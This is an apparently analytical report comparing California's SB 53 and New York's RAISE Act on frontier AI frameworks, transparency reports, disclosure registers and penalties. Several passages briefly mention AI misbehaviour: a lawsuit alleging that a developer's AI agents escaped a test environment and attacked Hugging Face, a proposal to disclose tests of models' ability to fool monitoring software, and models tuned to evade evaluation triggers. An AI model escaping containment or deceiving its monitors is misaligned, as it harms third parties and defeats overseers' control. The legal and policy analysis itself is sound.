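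A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the act, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it went further than the law. By Anthropic's account, the legal duty to follow a published framework applies to the new document. The act's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk covers both.

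### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not prevent a developer from weakening its commitments, but Anthropic argued for the law on the grounds that companies could no longer abandon them quietly.

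The act does not settle which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. Suppose a developer loosens a threshold on March 1, releases a model on March 10 that would have failed the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on March 30. The attorney general could argue that the published version was binding until the developer replaced it, and the developer could answer that it met the deadline.

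The act also leaves "material modification" undefined, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out, so the developer is the first to judge what counts as one. Zhu's main criticism is that a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. To measure how much goes unlisted, Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For eight revisions, the developer had published some account of the changes but not a fully marked-up copy. A reader relying on those accounts could not have identified 64 percent of the 392 material changes in these revisions. The share was 30 percent if mentioning the general class of commitment counted as identifying the change.

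In one example that predates the act, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up research and development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The revised version dropped the doubling and referred only to "historical rates", but Google DeepMind described the thresholds as sharpened when it announced the revision.

The share of unidentified changes rose from 60 percent in the three revisions before January 1, 2026, to 67 percent in the five after it. More than a third of the later changes come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the 30-day rule may not cover, but the figure is still 67 percent without them. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes, though checks with other language models gave similar results. The criticism of the drafting holds whatever the exact percentage,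 because readers need both versions to compare them and SB 53 does not require a developer to keep the old one online. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which would take them little work, since they presumably know what they changed.

### Two levels of transparency report

A developer of either tier must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must give only seven basic items, such as its website and the model's intended uses, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

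A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model.

The framework therefore determines much of what the report contains. The company has to summarize any demanding tests its framework calls for, but has little to summarize if the framework calls for few tests.

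Developers can include the report in a larger document such as a system card or model card, the technical description that many already publish with a new model. This avoids duplication, but it also lets the inconsistency between cards continue. The Assembly committee complained that the cards varied so much in depth that some models could falsely appear safer than others. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act contains no template and only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

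A company can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. Giving outside testers access to a model does not trigger the duty to publish, because the act excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An early-access program, in which customers do real work with the model and give feedback, is harder to classify. The company has to decide whether evaluation is the program's main purpose.

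### Redactions

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow. For example, a company might write that it has removed two paragraphs on how its filters detect requests about pathogens, because the details would help people evade them. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

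The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that not requiring confidential information at all would be better than making companies justify withholding it. The burden of justification is probably light in practice, because the act requires descriptions and summaries, and a developer can often leave out a detail without redacting anything or explaining the omission. The act also has no procedure for the state to request the full text. The rule that developers keep unredacted information for five years matters mostly if the attorney general investigates, because the evidence should still exist.

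### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use a model internally for months, for example to write code or help train the model's successor, before it owes a transparency report. The Assembly committee considered this period especially important because the most serious risks may emerge during it. Earlier versions of the bill would have made the risk assessments for internal models public. Under SB 53 as enacted, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

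Developers must send the summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. The trade groups called a quarterly summary unnecessary and warned that the state would be collecting material that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. The office receives the summaries through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries. The summaries are also left out of the office's annual public report, which covers only incidents.

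SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that it cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A developer would report, for example, whether its models run without human steering for minutes or days, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested its models' ability to fool the software that monitors them. They suggest giving the public an outline and regulators the sensitive details. Without an agreed list, one company could send twenty pages and another a paragraph, and the office would struggle to compare them.

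### When a model is "substantially modified"

Under SB 53, a developer first decides for itself whether the act covers it. Each time it updates a model, it also decides whether the new version is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. The act does not define that phrase, but the developer must describe in its framework how it makes that decision. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a lawyers' summary, interprets this as leaving the definition to the framework. A court might not go quite so far, because the duty to report is separate from the duty to describe, and courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. An attorney general could therefore argue that an absurdly narrow definition does not excuse a missing report.

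Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, having published its framework before training starts. In April 2026 its engineers begin using the model for their own work, after any review the framework requires. At the end of June the company sends the state a summary of its risk assessment. It releases the model to customers on July 14, with a system card containing the seven basic items and the four summaries.

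In October the company trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using another 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model becomes much better at finding security flaws in software. If the framework counts any large gain on a cybersecurity test as a substantial modification, the company needs a new report on the day it releases the update. If the framework requires a report only when further training adds at least a tenth to the model's compute, the company doesn't need one, because this update added about 7 percent. Both rules are simple and published, and the second would allow the company to release a major update without a new risk summary.

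In November the company shortens the model's standing instructions and installs a faster filter for dangerous chemistry requests, without changing the weights. The company considers this a minor change, and most people would not call the result a substantially modified model. But if the new filter misses requests that the old one caught, customers are using a less safe product than the one described in the system card. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that developers can change a system's behavior through its instructions, filters or routing (which model answers which request) while its public name stays the same. Of the nine companies it examined that sell access to models, only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one in the safety report.

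They propose replacing vague terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers. A jump in capability would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behavior would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a logged disclosure. Under that system, the October update would need a full evaluation and the November one would need at least a log entry. They concede that companies could tune their models to the tests that set off the triggers, so they suggest rotating the tests.

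Some developers have started to write their own triggers. In the June 2026 version of its framework, xAI (2026) lists the release of an updated model and a serious incident among the events that "may" prompt a smaller evaluation to check whether its evaluation report needs updating.

A frontier developer in the lower tier must publish a new report for a substantially modified model, but it has no duty to write a framework. It can therefore decide each time whether a modification is substantial without telling anyone what rule it used.

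## December 2025 to March 2026: New York rewrites the RAISE Act and adds a register

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill measured a developer's size by its spending on training instead of its revenue. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to a summary on Granted AI. Each model had to pass both a compute test and a cost threshold, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The bill had no lower tier, so a company below these thresholds had no duties.

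The bill would have required large developers to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, the financial news site PYMNTS reported. It would also have barred them from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A New York court might therefore have had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. Courts don't have that task under SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their own plans, follow them and describe them truthfully.

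The first version also had a rule on distillation, which SB 53 lacks. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, explained that a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Suppose a developer spent $150 million training a teacher model and $8 million distilling a student from it. The student would have been a frontier model regardless of how many operations its training took. Under SB 53, the student's status depends on whether its compute total includes the teacher's, which the act doesn't specify. New York's rewrite dropped the distillation rule, so the question is now open in both states.

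### The governor's bargain

Technology companies lobbied against the bill through the second half of 2025, and Hochul took almost until the end of the year, when it would have died without her signature. According to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, she first proposed replacing almost the whole text with one modeled on SB 53. Legislators resisted changes on that scale. The two sides agreed to use California's law as the base but keep several provisions that went further, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a dedicated office.

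On December 19 Hochul signed the bill as the legislature had passed it in June, after lawmakers agreed to pass her changes in the new year. For three months, the enacted law and the promised changes had different tests for who was covered. An analysis in the National Law Review explained the promised thresholds instead of the enacted ones. Kilpatrick used the enacted text and advised companies near SB 53's thresholds to plan a separate assessment for New York.

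Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, introduced the amendment on January 8, 2026. It passed the second chamber on March 11, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It also moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. The first version was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it appears to have been in force on paper for about a week.

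| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Test of size | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates |
| Smaller developers of frontier models | No duties | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if distillation cost over $5 million | No specific rule |
| Release of dangerous models | Not allowed if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
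| Safety document | Published and sent to two state bodies | Published |
| Register of developers | None | Disclosure statement and public list |

Hochul presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. California and New York now require the same framework and transparency reports, so a developer can write each document once.

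Federal pressure gave New York another reason to align its law with California's. On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Two state laws that share most of their wording are harder to criticize as conflicting. Even so, a White House official was still complaining about a patchwork of state laws in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The benchmark did not stay unified either, because the Illinois law adds independent audits from 2027.

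The rewrite deleted the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. It also removed the duty to send safety protocols to the state and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. These are real losses, and they support the view that the rewrite weakened the act. The legislature could have answered the objection that "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard by making it more precise instead of deleting the ban.

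The effect on coverage is more mixed. A lab with no sales that spends $150 million on a model of 2 × 10^26 operations would have had every duty under the first version, but now has only the basic ones. A company with $2 billion in sales that trains a single model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $70 million would not have been covered by the first version, but the amended version puts it in the top tier. Cases like the second should become more common as computing gets cheaper, which was also the weakness of SB 1047's cost test. Revenue is also somewhat easier for outsiders to check than the cost of a training run, which few developers publish.

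### The disclosure statement

The main addition to California's model is section 1428 of New York's General Business Law. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
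- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its principal owners;
- three people whom the state can contact.

A private company must list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years. A public company must list only those who currently own at least 50 percent. Anthropic, now a public company, will therefore not have to name Amazon or Google, whose stakes are well above 5 percent. The state loses little information, since federal securities filings normally reveal large stakes in public companies.

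The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes materially. The New York office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

Section 1428 gives the office no procedure for approving or rejecting a developer, although it reads like a licensing rule. A company that files a complete statement and pays can keep operating. The statement does not have to include the compute used for any model or the company's revenue, the two figures that determine whether the company has to file. The office will know who owns a developer but not how the developer concluded that it was covered.

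A company that decides the law does not cover it files nothing. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, may or may not have passed 10^26 operations with K3.1 Pro. If it does not appear on the list in January, a reader will not be able to tell whether it is below the compute or revenue threshold, thinks New York's law does not reach it, or is ignoring the law.

The list still gives outsiders a way to check coverage that California does not. Since the two states define a large frontier developer in the same way, a company that publishes a framework to comply with SB 53 and offers its models in New York should also be on New York's list. If it is missing, a reporter or an official can ask why. This check works only for companies that have accepted coverage in at least one state. The RAISE Act also has no procedure for leaving the list, so when a name disappears, readers may not learn whether the company's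 revenue fell or it failed to renew.

Sharing the office's costs gives developers a modest reason to watch each other. The act requires them to cover the office's expenses in "pro rata" shares but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office spent $5 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If a competitor that had wrongly stayed out were made to file, each share would fall to about $833,000, a saving of about $167,000. That is a trivial sum for these companies, though they might care more about the rival's unfair advantage. If the office divided its costs by revenue, it would first have to collect every filer's revenue, one of the figures the statute left out.

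### What the New York office can add by rule

The office can fill some of these gaps without the legislature. Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could require developers to report compute and revenue. Section 1429 lets it make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it copies of their frameworks. The office must also agree before a developer can submit its summaries of risk from internal use on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas a California developer only has to tell the state.

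With compute and revenue figures from every filer, the office could see how each company counts. If one developer included the compute for its teacher models and another did not, or one reported gross cloud sales and another net, a rule could set a single method. A company near a threshold could then look up the method instead of choosing the interpretation that suited it.

It is less clear whether the office could require a filing from a company that thinks it is not covered. Much depends on which test the company believes it fails. A lab with a frontier model and $450 million in revenue already owes transparency and incident reports under the act, so the office could probably also require it, by rule, to state its revenue each year and list the affiliates it counted.

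Section 1425 limits the whole act to frontier models, so the act doesn't cover a company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The office could argue that it needs reports from just below the threshold to find out which models the act covers, but a court would probably rule that an agency cannot extend its own jurisdiction that way. The office can therefore probably address mistakes over revenue and affiliates, but requiring companies to report models just below the compute threshold would need a new law.

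It had little time to do either before the act took effect. The legislature did not name the office, and Hochul has since called it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, 2026, she announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the security company Theta Lake. Staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that DIGIT would hire more people over the following weeks and months.

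The office opened an online portal on November 10 and gave large frontier developers until January 1 to register. The portal is behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so the public cannot see whether the form requires more information than the statute does. Neither the act nor the state's announcement named any company that had to register. Bot Mutiny's account of the launch mentions no proposed regulation, and neither does EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), which covers the following week. Developers deciding in late 2026 whether to register seem to have had only the statute's definitions to guide them.

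A state spokesperson also declined to specify what happens to a company that does not register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The article names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. Both are clearly covered, and the lack of specifics matters more to a company that has reason to doubt whether it is.

### Developers outside New York and California

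The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a large enough model, and doesn't mention where. Read literally, it would apply to a company that trained a model in Seoul and never offered it to an American. A court is unlikely to go that far, because California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature makes that clear. But SB 53 doesn't define the limit, so the company has to work it out for itself.

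The table applies both laws to models above 10^26 operations. The California column is partly a prediction because no court has ruled on the question.

| Where the model is | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in California, used only by the developer's staff there | Not covered | Covered |
| Trained and used only in Texas | Not covered | Doubtful |
| Trained in China, offered through an app in both states | Covered | Probably covered |
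| Trained in China, with weights anyone can download | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Trained in Europe and offered only there | Not covered | Doubtful |

A state can regulate what outsiders sell within its borders. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold there, even though most of the farms are in other states. The comparison reasonably fits an app that Californians use, but not a model that nobody in the state can use.

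New York's clause also has a gap for models that a company uses only internally. A developer could train a model in California and let only its staff there use it, and New York would receive no summary of the risks. That might change if even one employee used the model from a New York office, because the model would then be operating partly in the state, so developers with New York staff will have to check who has access.

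The rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. A Chinese developer that posts its weights on a public download site probably deploys the model in New York, because New Yorkers can download it. If the developer blocked downloads from New York, copies would still spread, and someone in the state would soon run the model. The act as a whole would then apply to the model. But the duty to file a disclosure statement applies only when the developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in New York, and the developer could argue that it had done none of these.

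Even a clear duty is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The state might then pursue the American cloud company that hosts the model, but whether it could do so depends partly on the wording of section 1428. The section's ban applies to large frontier developers, while its penalty clause covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The act never defines "large frontier model". The term most likely means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but it could also mean an unusually large model, whoever made it.

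A New York host running a model whose foreign developer had not registered would have a good argument against being fined. Taken literally, the clause might let the office fine the host, but it penalizes the lack of a statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the act as excluding companies that merely host or license a model.

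The clause also mistakenly refers to operating a model "in part" in New York, while the ban covers models operating there "in whole or in part". A developer that did all its work in the state could argue that the penalty does not apply to it. A court would probably reject this, since doing all of something includes doing part of it, but the office could remove the doubt with a short rule defining both phrases.

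The RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to the state's research institutions. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption. The difference has little effect for now, because a training run above 10^26 operations is beyond a normal university budget. New York's exemption does not cover universities in other states. It also does not cover a New York university that sells access to its model, because that is no longer academic research.

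## What false statements and missing documents cost in each state

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain the same two rules against false statements. Frontier developers in both tiers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not make one about whether they have implemented or comply with their frontier AI frameworks. Both acts exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The text of SB 53 on AGORA does not limit the rules to published documents, so they also cover a blog post, an interview or a confidential summary sent to the state.

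Neither act defines "materially", but American securities law has a settled test. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding how to vote. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission treats an advertising claim as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice. A court applying the AI laws would probably ask whether the statement would matter to someone judging how dangerous a model is. Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 4 percent of restricted questions about weapons. The error is trivial if the true figure was 4.1 percent, but material if it was 14 percent and the company's framework forbids release above 5 percent, because the company should not have released the model.

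In 1988 the court added that the importance of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. That reasoning suits catastrophic risk, because even a small misstatement of the odds could matter when the harm involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The exemption applies only if the developer was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose the 4 percent figure was wrong because the testers had set up the model badly. If they had followed normal checks and believed the result, the exemption applies. If an engineer had warned them and nobody looked into it, the company may have been sincere but was not reasonable. Securities fraud normally requires intent or recklessness, so a careless company is more exposed to liability under these rules.

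California added the exemption late; the July 2025 version of SB 53 did not include it. New York's first version barred false or misleading statements only if a developer made them knowingly, but it also covered knowing omissions, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The current rules don't mention omissions. Leaving something out can still make a statement misleading, for example if a company reports the one safety test its model passed but not the three it failed. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2024, when it held that one of the main securities fraud rules covers half-truths but not pure silence.

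### When "we are not covered" is unlawful

A developer that wrongly concludes it isn't covered and says nothing has made no false statement. Its violation is the failure to publish, and the good-faith exemption doesn't apply to that. If a lab left its teacher models out of its compute total on a reasonable reading of SB 53, and a court later decided that they counted, the lab would have broken the law by not publishing a framework. Its good faith could at most reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

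A lab that comments on whether it is a frontier developer takes a further risk, which depends on what it says. The table assumes that the lab actually is one.

| What the lab does | The rules on false statements | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | No breach | None for silence alone, in most cases |
| Says "SB 53 does not apply to us" | Probably no breach, because the statement is about the law and not about risk | Possible deception if customers rely on it |
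| Gives a false compute figure below 10^26 | Arguable | Possible deception of customers or investors |
| Says its model is too small to pose a catastrophic risk | Breach, if the claim is false and the lab had no reasonable basis for it | Possible deception |
| Claims to follow a voluntary safety policy that it ignores | Probable breach, because the claim is about managing catastrophic risk | Possible deception |

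The rules on false statements bind only frontier developers, so an attorney general must first prove that the lab is one, using the same evidence of compute that a case about missing documents requires. Laws against deceiving customers or investors apply to any business, so they are easier to use when the lab's status is in doubt.

### What the penalty clauses cover

The main penalty clause in each state covers the same four failures by a large frontier developer:

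- not publishing or sending a compliant document that the act requires;
- making a statement that breaks the rules above;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own framework.

Because the framework must be "compliant," publishing one that skips any of the ten required topics can count as a violation, just as publishing none does. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of the last kind of failure.

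California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's act states that it gives private parties no right to sue. Both states tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but neither act lists what makes a violation severe.

At the Assembly committee's hearing in September 2025, Wiener described a $1 million penalty per violation and said smaller developers would "all have some level of obligation", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Both statements were accurate, but the penalty doesn't apply to smaller developers' obligations, which include the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

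The revenue test therefore affects a developer's exposure to penalties as well as how much it has to write. If a court finds that the lab with $50 million in revenue is not controlled by its 30 percent investor, which is worth hundreds of billions, the lab does not have to publish a framework. It also avoids any penalty under the main clause for the transparency reports it did owe.

California has one remedy against developers in both tiers. An employee who works on safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting a violation can sue, ask for a quick court order and recover legal fees. The remedy protects an employee who reports a missing document but doesn't make the company publish the document.

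### Whether consumer protection law fills the gap

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act, and courts treat a breach of almost any other law as unlawful under it. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek up to $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the conduct. The law appears to cover a smaller developer that skips a transparency report.

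The developer's lawyers would argue that the legislature chose to penalize only large developers, and that a general law should not undo that choice. The attorney general has the stronger argument. SB 53 states that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and its restriction on who can sue applies only to the penalty "described in this section". In 2013 the California Supreme Court let customers bring an unfair competition claim based on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly.

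The maximum penalty for a missing report could be only $2,500, if a court counts it as one violation. Courts sometimes count violations by the number of people a business misled. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each communication. But nobody receives a missing report, so a court would probably count far fewer violations.

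A court order to publish the report would be more useful, and a company that disobeyed it could face fines for contempt. Neither act's main penalty clause mentions such orders, so the Unfair Competition Law also matters in cases against large developers. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it would both have let the state attorney general seek an injunction, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

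California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment before they attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. To penalize such an assurance under SB 53, the state would have to show that it concerned catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold for deaths or damage, but the state can prove deception under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that.

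New York's nearest equivalent is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The section counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single missing report on a widely used model may be enough. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, leaves other remedies in place. A court can order the business to stop the conduct, compensate victims or give up profits, but the section sets no fixed penalty per violation.

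Profits would be hard to claim here, since few customers buy a model because of its transparency report. Judges have also become warier of very large awards under the section. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $500 million against Donald Trump as excessive but kept other restrictions on his business. In both states, then, an attorney general can probably use general law to make a smaller developer publish, but that law does little to punish the developer for not having published.

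### One year of misclassification

Suppose a company earned just over $500 million in 2026 and releases three frontier models in 2027, the first year both laws apply. It wrongly concludes that all its models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so it publishes nothing. It owes eight documents in each state: a framework, three transparency reports and four quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

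If each document is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is 8 × $1 million = $8 million in California and $1 million + 7 × $3 million = $22 million in New York. Under New York's company register, there is a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every minute. The New York office can impose the daily penalty after a hearing, without going to court, and can also collect the company's unpaid share of the office's costs.

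Several points of drafting could change these totals:

- The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A company that never assessed the risk could argue that it had nothing to summarize, which would cut the maximum to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. This would reward the company for doing no safety work, and a court might reject it for that reason.
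- New York's act does not specify whether a "subsequent" violation can come before the state has penalized the first one. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the $3 million maximum as being for "repeat violations". If all eight counted as first violations, the maximum would be $8 million.
- The disclosure statement is arguably also a document that the company had to transmit. As a ninth violation, it could add $3 million in New York on top of the daily penalty.
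- An unreported critical safety incident would add up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York.

The company may also avoid a penalty if the state sues too late. California normally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty and four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general could argue that the violation continues for as long as the document is missing, but SB 53 doesn't resolve this.

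If the maximum penalties total $8 million in one state and $22.4 million in the other, a company that expected to be caught would face a combined maximum of about 6 percent of its annual revenue. The table multiplies the maximums by several probabilities that the states discover the error and win. These probabilities are illustrative, and the combined figures assume that both states act or neither does.

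| Chance of being caught | California | New York | Both | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.0 million | $22.4 million | $30.4 million | 6.1% |
| 50% | $4.0 million | $11.2 million | $15.2 million | 3.0% |
| 25% | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $7.6 million | 1.5% |
| 10% | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $3.0 million | 0.6% |
| 5% | $0.4 million | $1.1 million | $1.5 million | 0.3% |

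Suppose compliance would take ten specialists at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. Under both states' laws, a company that cared only about money would comply if it thought its chance of being caught was above 13 percent. Under California's law alone, the threshold would be 50 percent. Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty for a first offense. If they imposed a fifth of it, the threshold under both laws would rise to about 66 percent, and California's penalties alone would never outweigh the savings from not complying.

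Few companies decide this way. If investors or large customers caught a lab hiding its status, the lab could lose far more than $30 million in business, and lawyers who know about a violation will usually advise against it. The calculation matters most for a company that is unsure whether the law covers it and is deciding how thoroughly to check.

For the largest developers the penalties are tiny. OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 would cover the $30.4 million in about 20 hours.

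### The cuts in the maximum penalties

California's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million in the September 2025 amendments. New York's March 2026 rewrite made the same cut for a first violation and lowered the maximum for each later one, originally $30 million, to $3 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's final penalties much more lenient than those of SB 1047, which would have reached 10 percent of a model's training compute cost for a first offense and 30 percent for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. But the committee's summary ties the SB 1047 penalties to deaths, damage, theft or an imminent danger to the public, so they would not have applied to a missing document alone.

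Before the cut in California, the $10 million maximum in the committee's July version applied only to a repeated violation that was knowing and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Other violations carried much lower penalties, and a company could avoid the penalty for a first minor violation by publishing the document within 30 days of a warning. The table shows the penalties under both versions for the eight missing documents.

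| The company's failure | July 2025 version | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, no material risk | $70,000, if it publishes the first document after a warning | $8 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $800,000 | $8 million |
| Knowing, with material risk | $71 million | $8 million |

The amendments therefore raised the maximum penalty for ordinary missing paperwork and lowered it for the most dangerous conduct. This is odd for a law about catastrophes, although judges can still set a low penalty for an honest mistake.

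New York cut its penalties more uniformly. At the original rates, eight violations could have cost $220 million, but the first version of the act did not require transparency reports, so there would have been fewer missing documents.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted penalties only for material failures, and at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state could impose a penalty. Such a grace period makes sense for a company that accepts it is covered and files a report late. But it would remove most of the risk of staying silent for a company that has decided the law doesn't cover it, because the company could wait for a letter from the attorney general and then publish without penalty. Limiting the grace period to companies that come forward before the state contacts them would avoid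 this.

The argument for low penalties is stronger when a company breaks its own framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves, and a large fine for each broken commitment would encourage them to commit to less. That reasoning doesn't apply when a framework is missing, but each act sets the same maximum penalty for both violations. A developer that publishes a detailed framework and breaks it in five places could owe California up to $5 million, while one that never publishes a framework could owe up to $1 million for that failure.

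The usual economic argument is that the harder a violation is to detect, the larger the penalty needs to be. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) credits the $1 million penalty with "some enforcement leverage" but argues that accountability also needs the capacity to investigate and impose meaningful consequences. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $393 million.

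Larger penalties would still do little to deter a company that expects never to be found. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener at the September hearing whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, agreed that such people were "not going to raise their hand" and said the state would have to rely on employees to come forward.

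## 2026: what developers published in the first year

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, before SB 53 required them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twenty had promised to, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A developer with a policy already online could therefore have met much of the new duty by leaving it there.

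### Which companies published a framework

The table covers eight large American companies. The last four documents are voluntary policies from before Newsom signed SB 53.

| Company | Document | Date | What it states about SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025 | It is the company's SB 53 framework |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; new version June 2026 | It "complies with" the act |
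| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | It is the company's SB 53 framework |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | July 14, 2025 | Nothing; older than the act |
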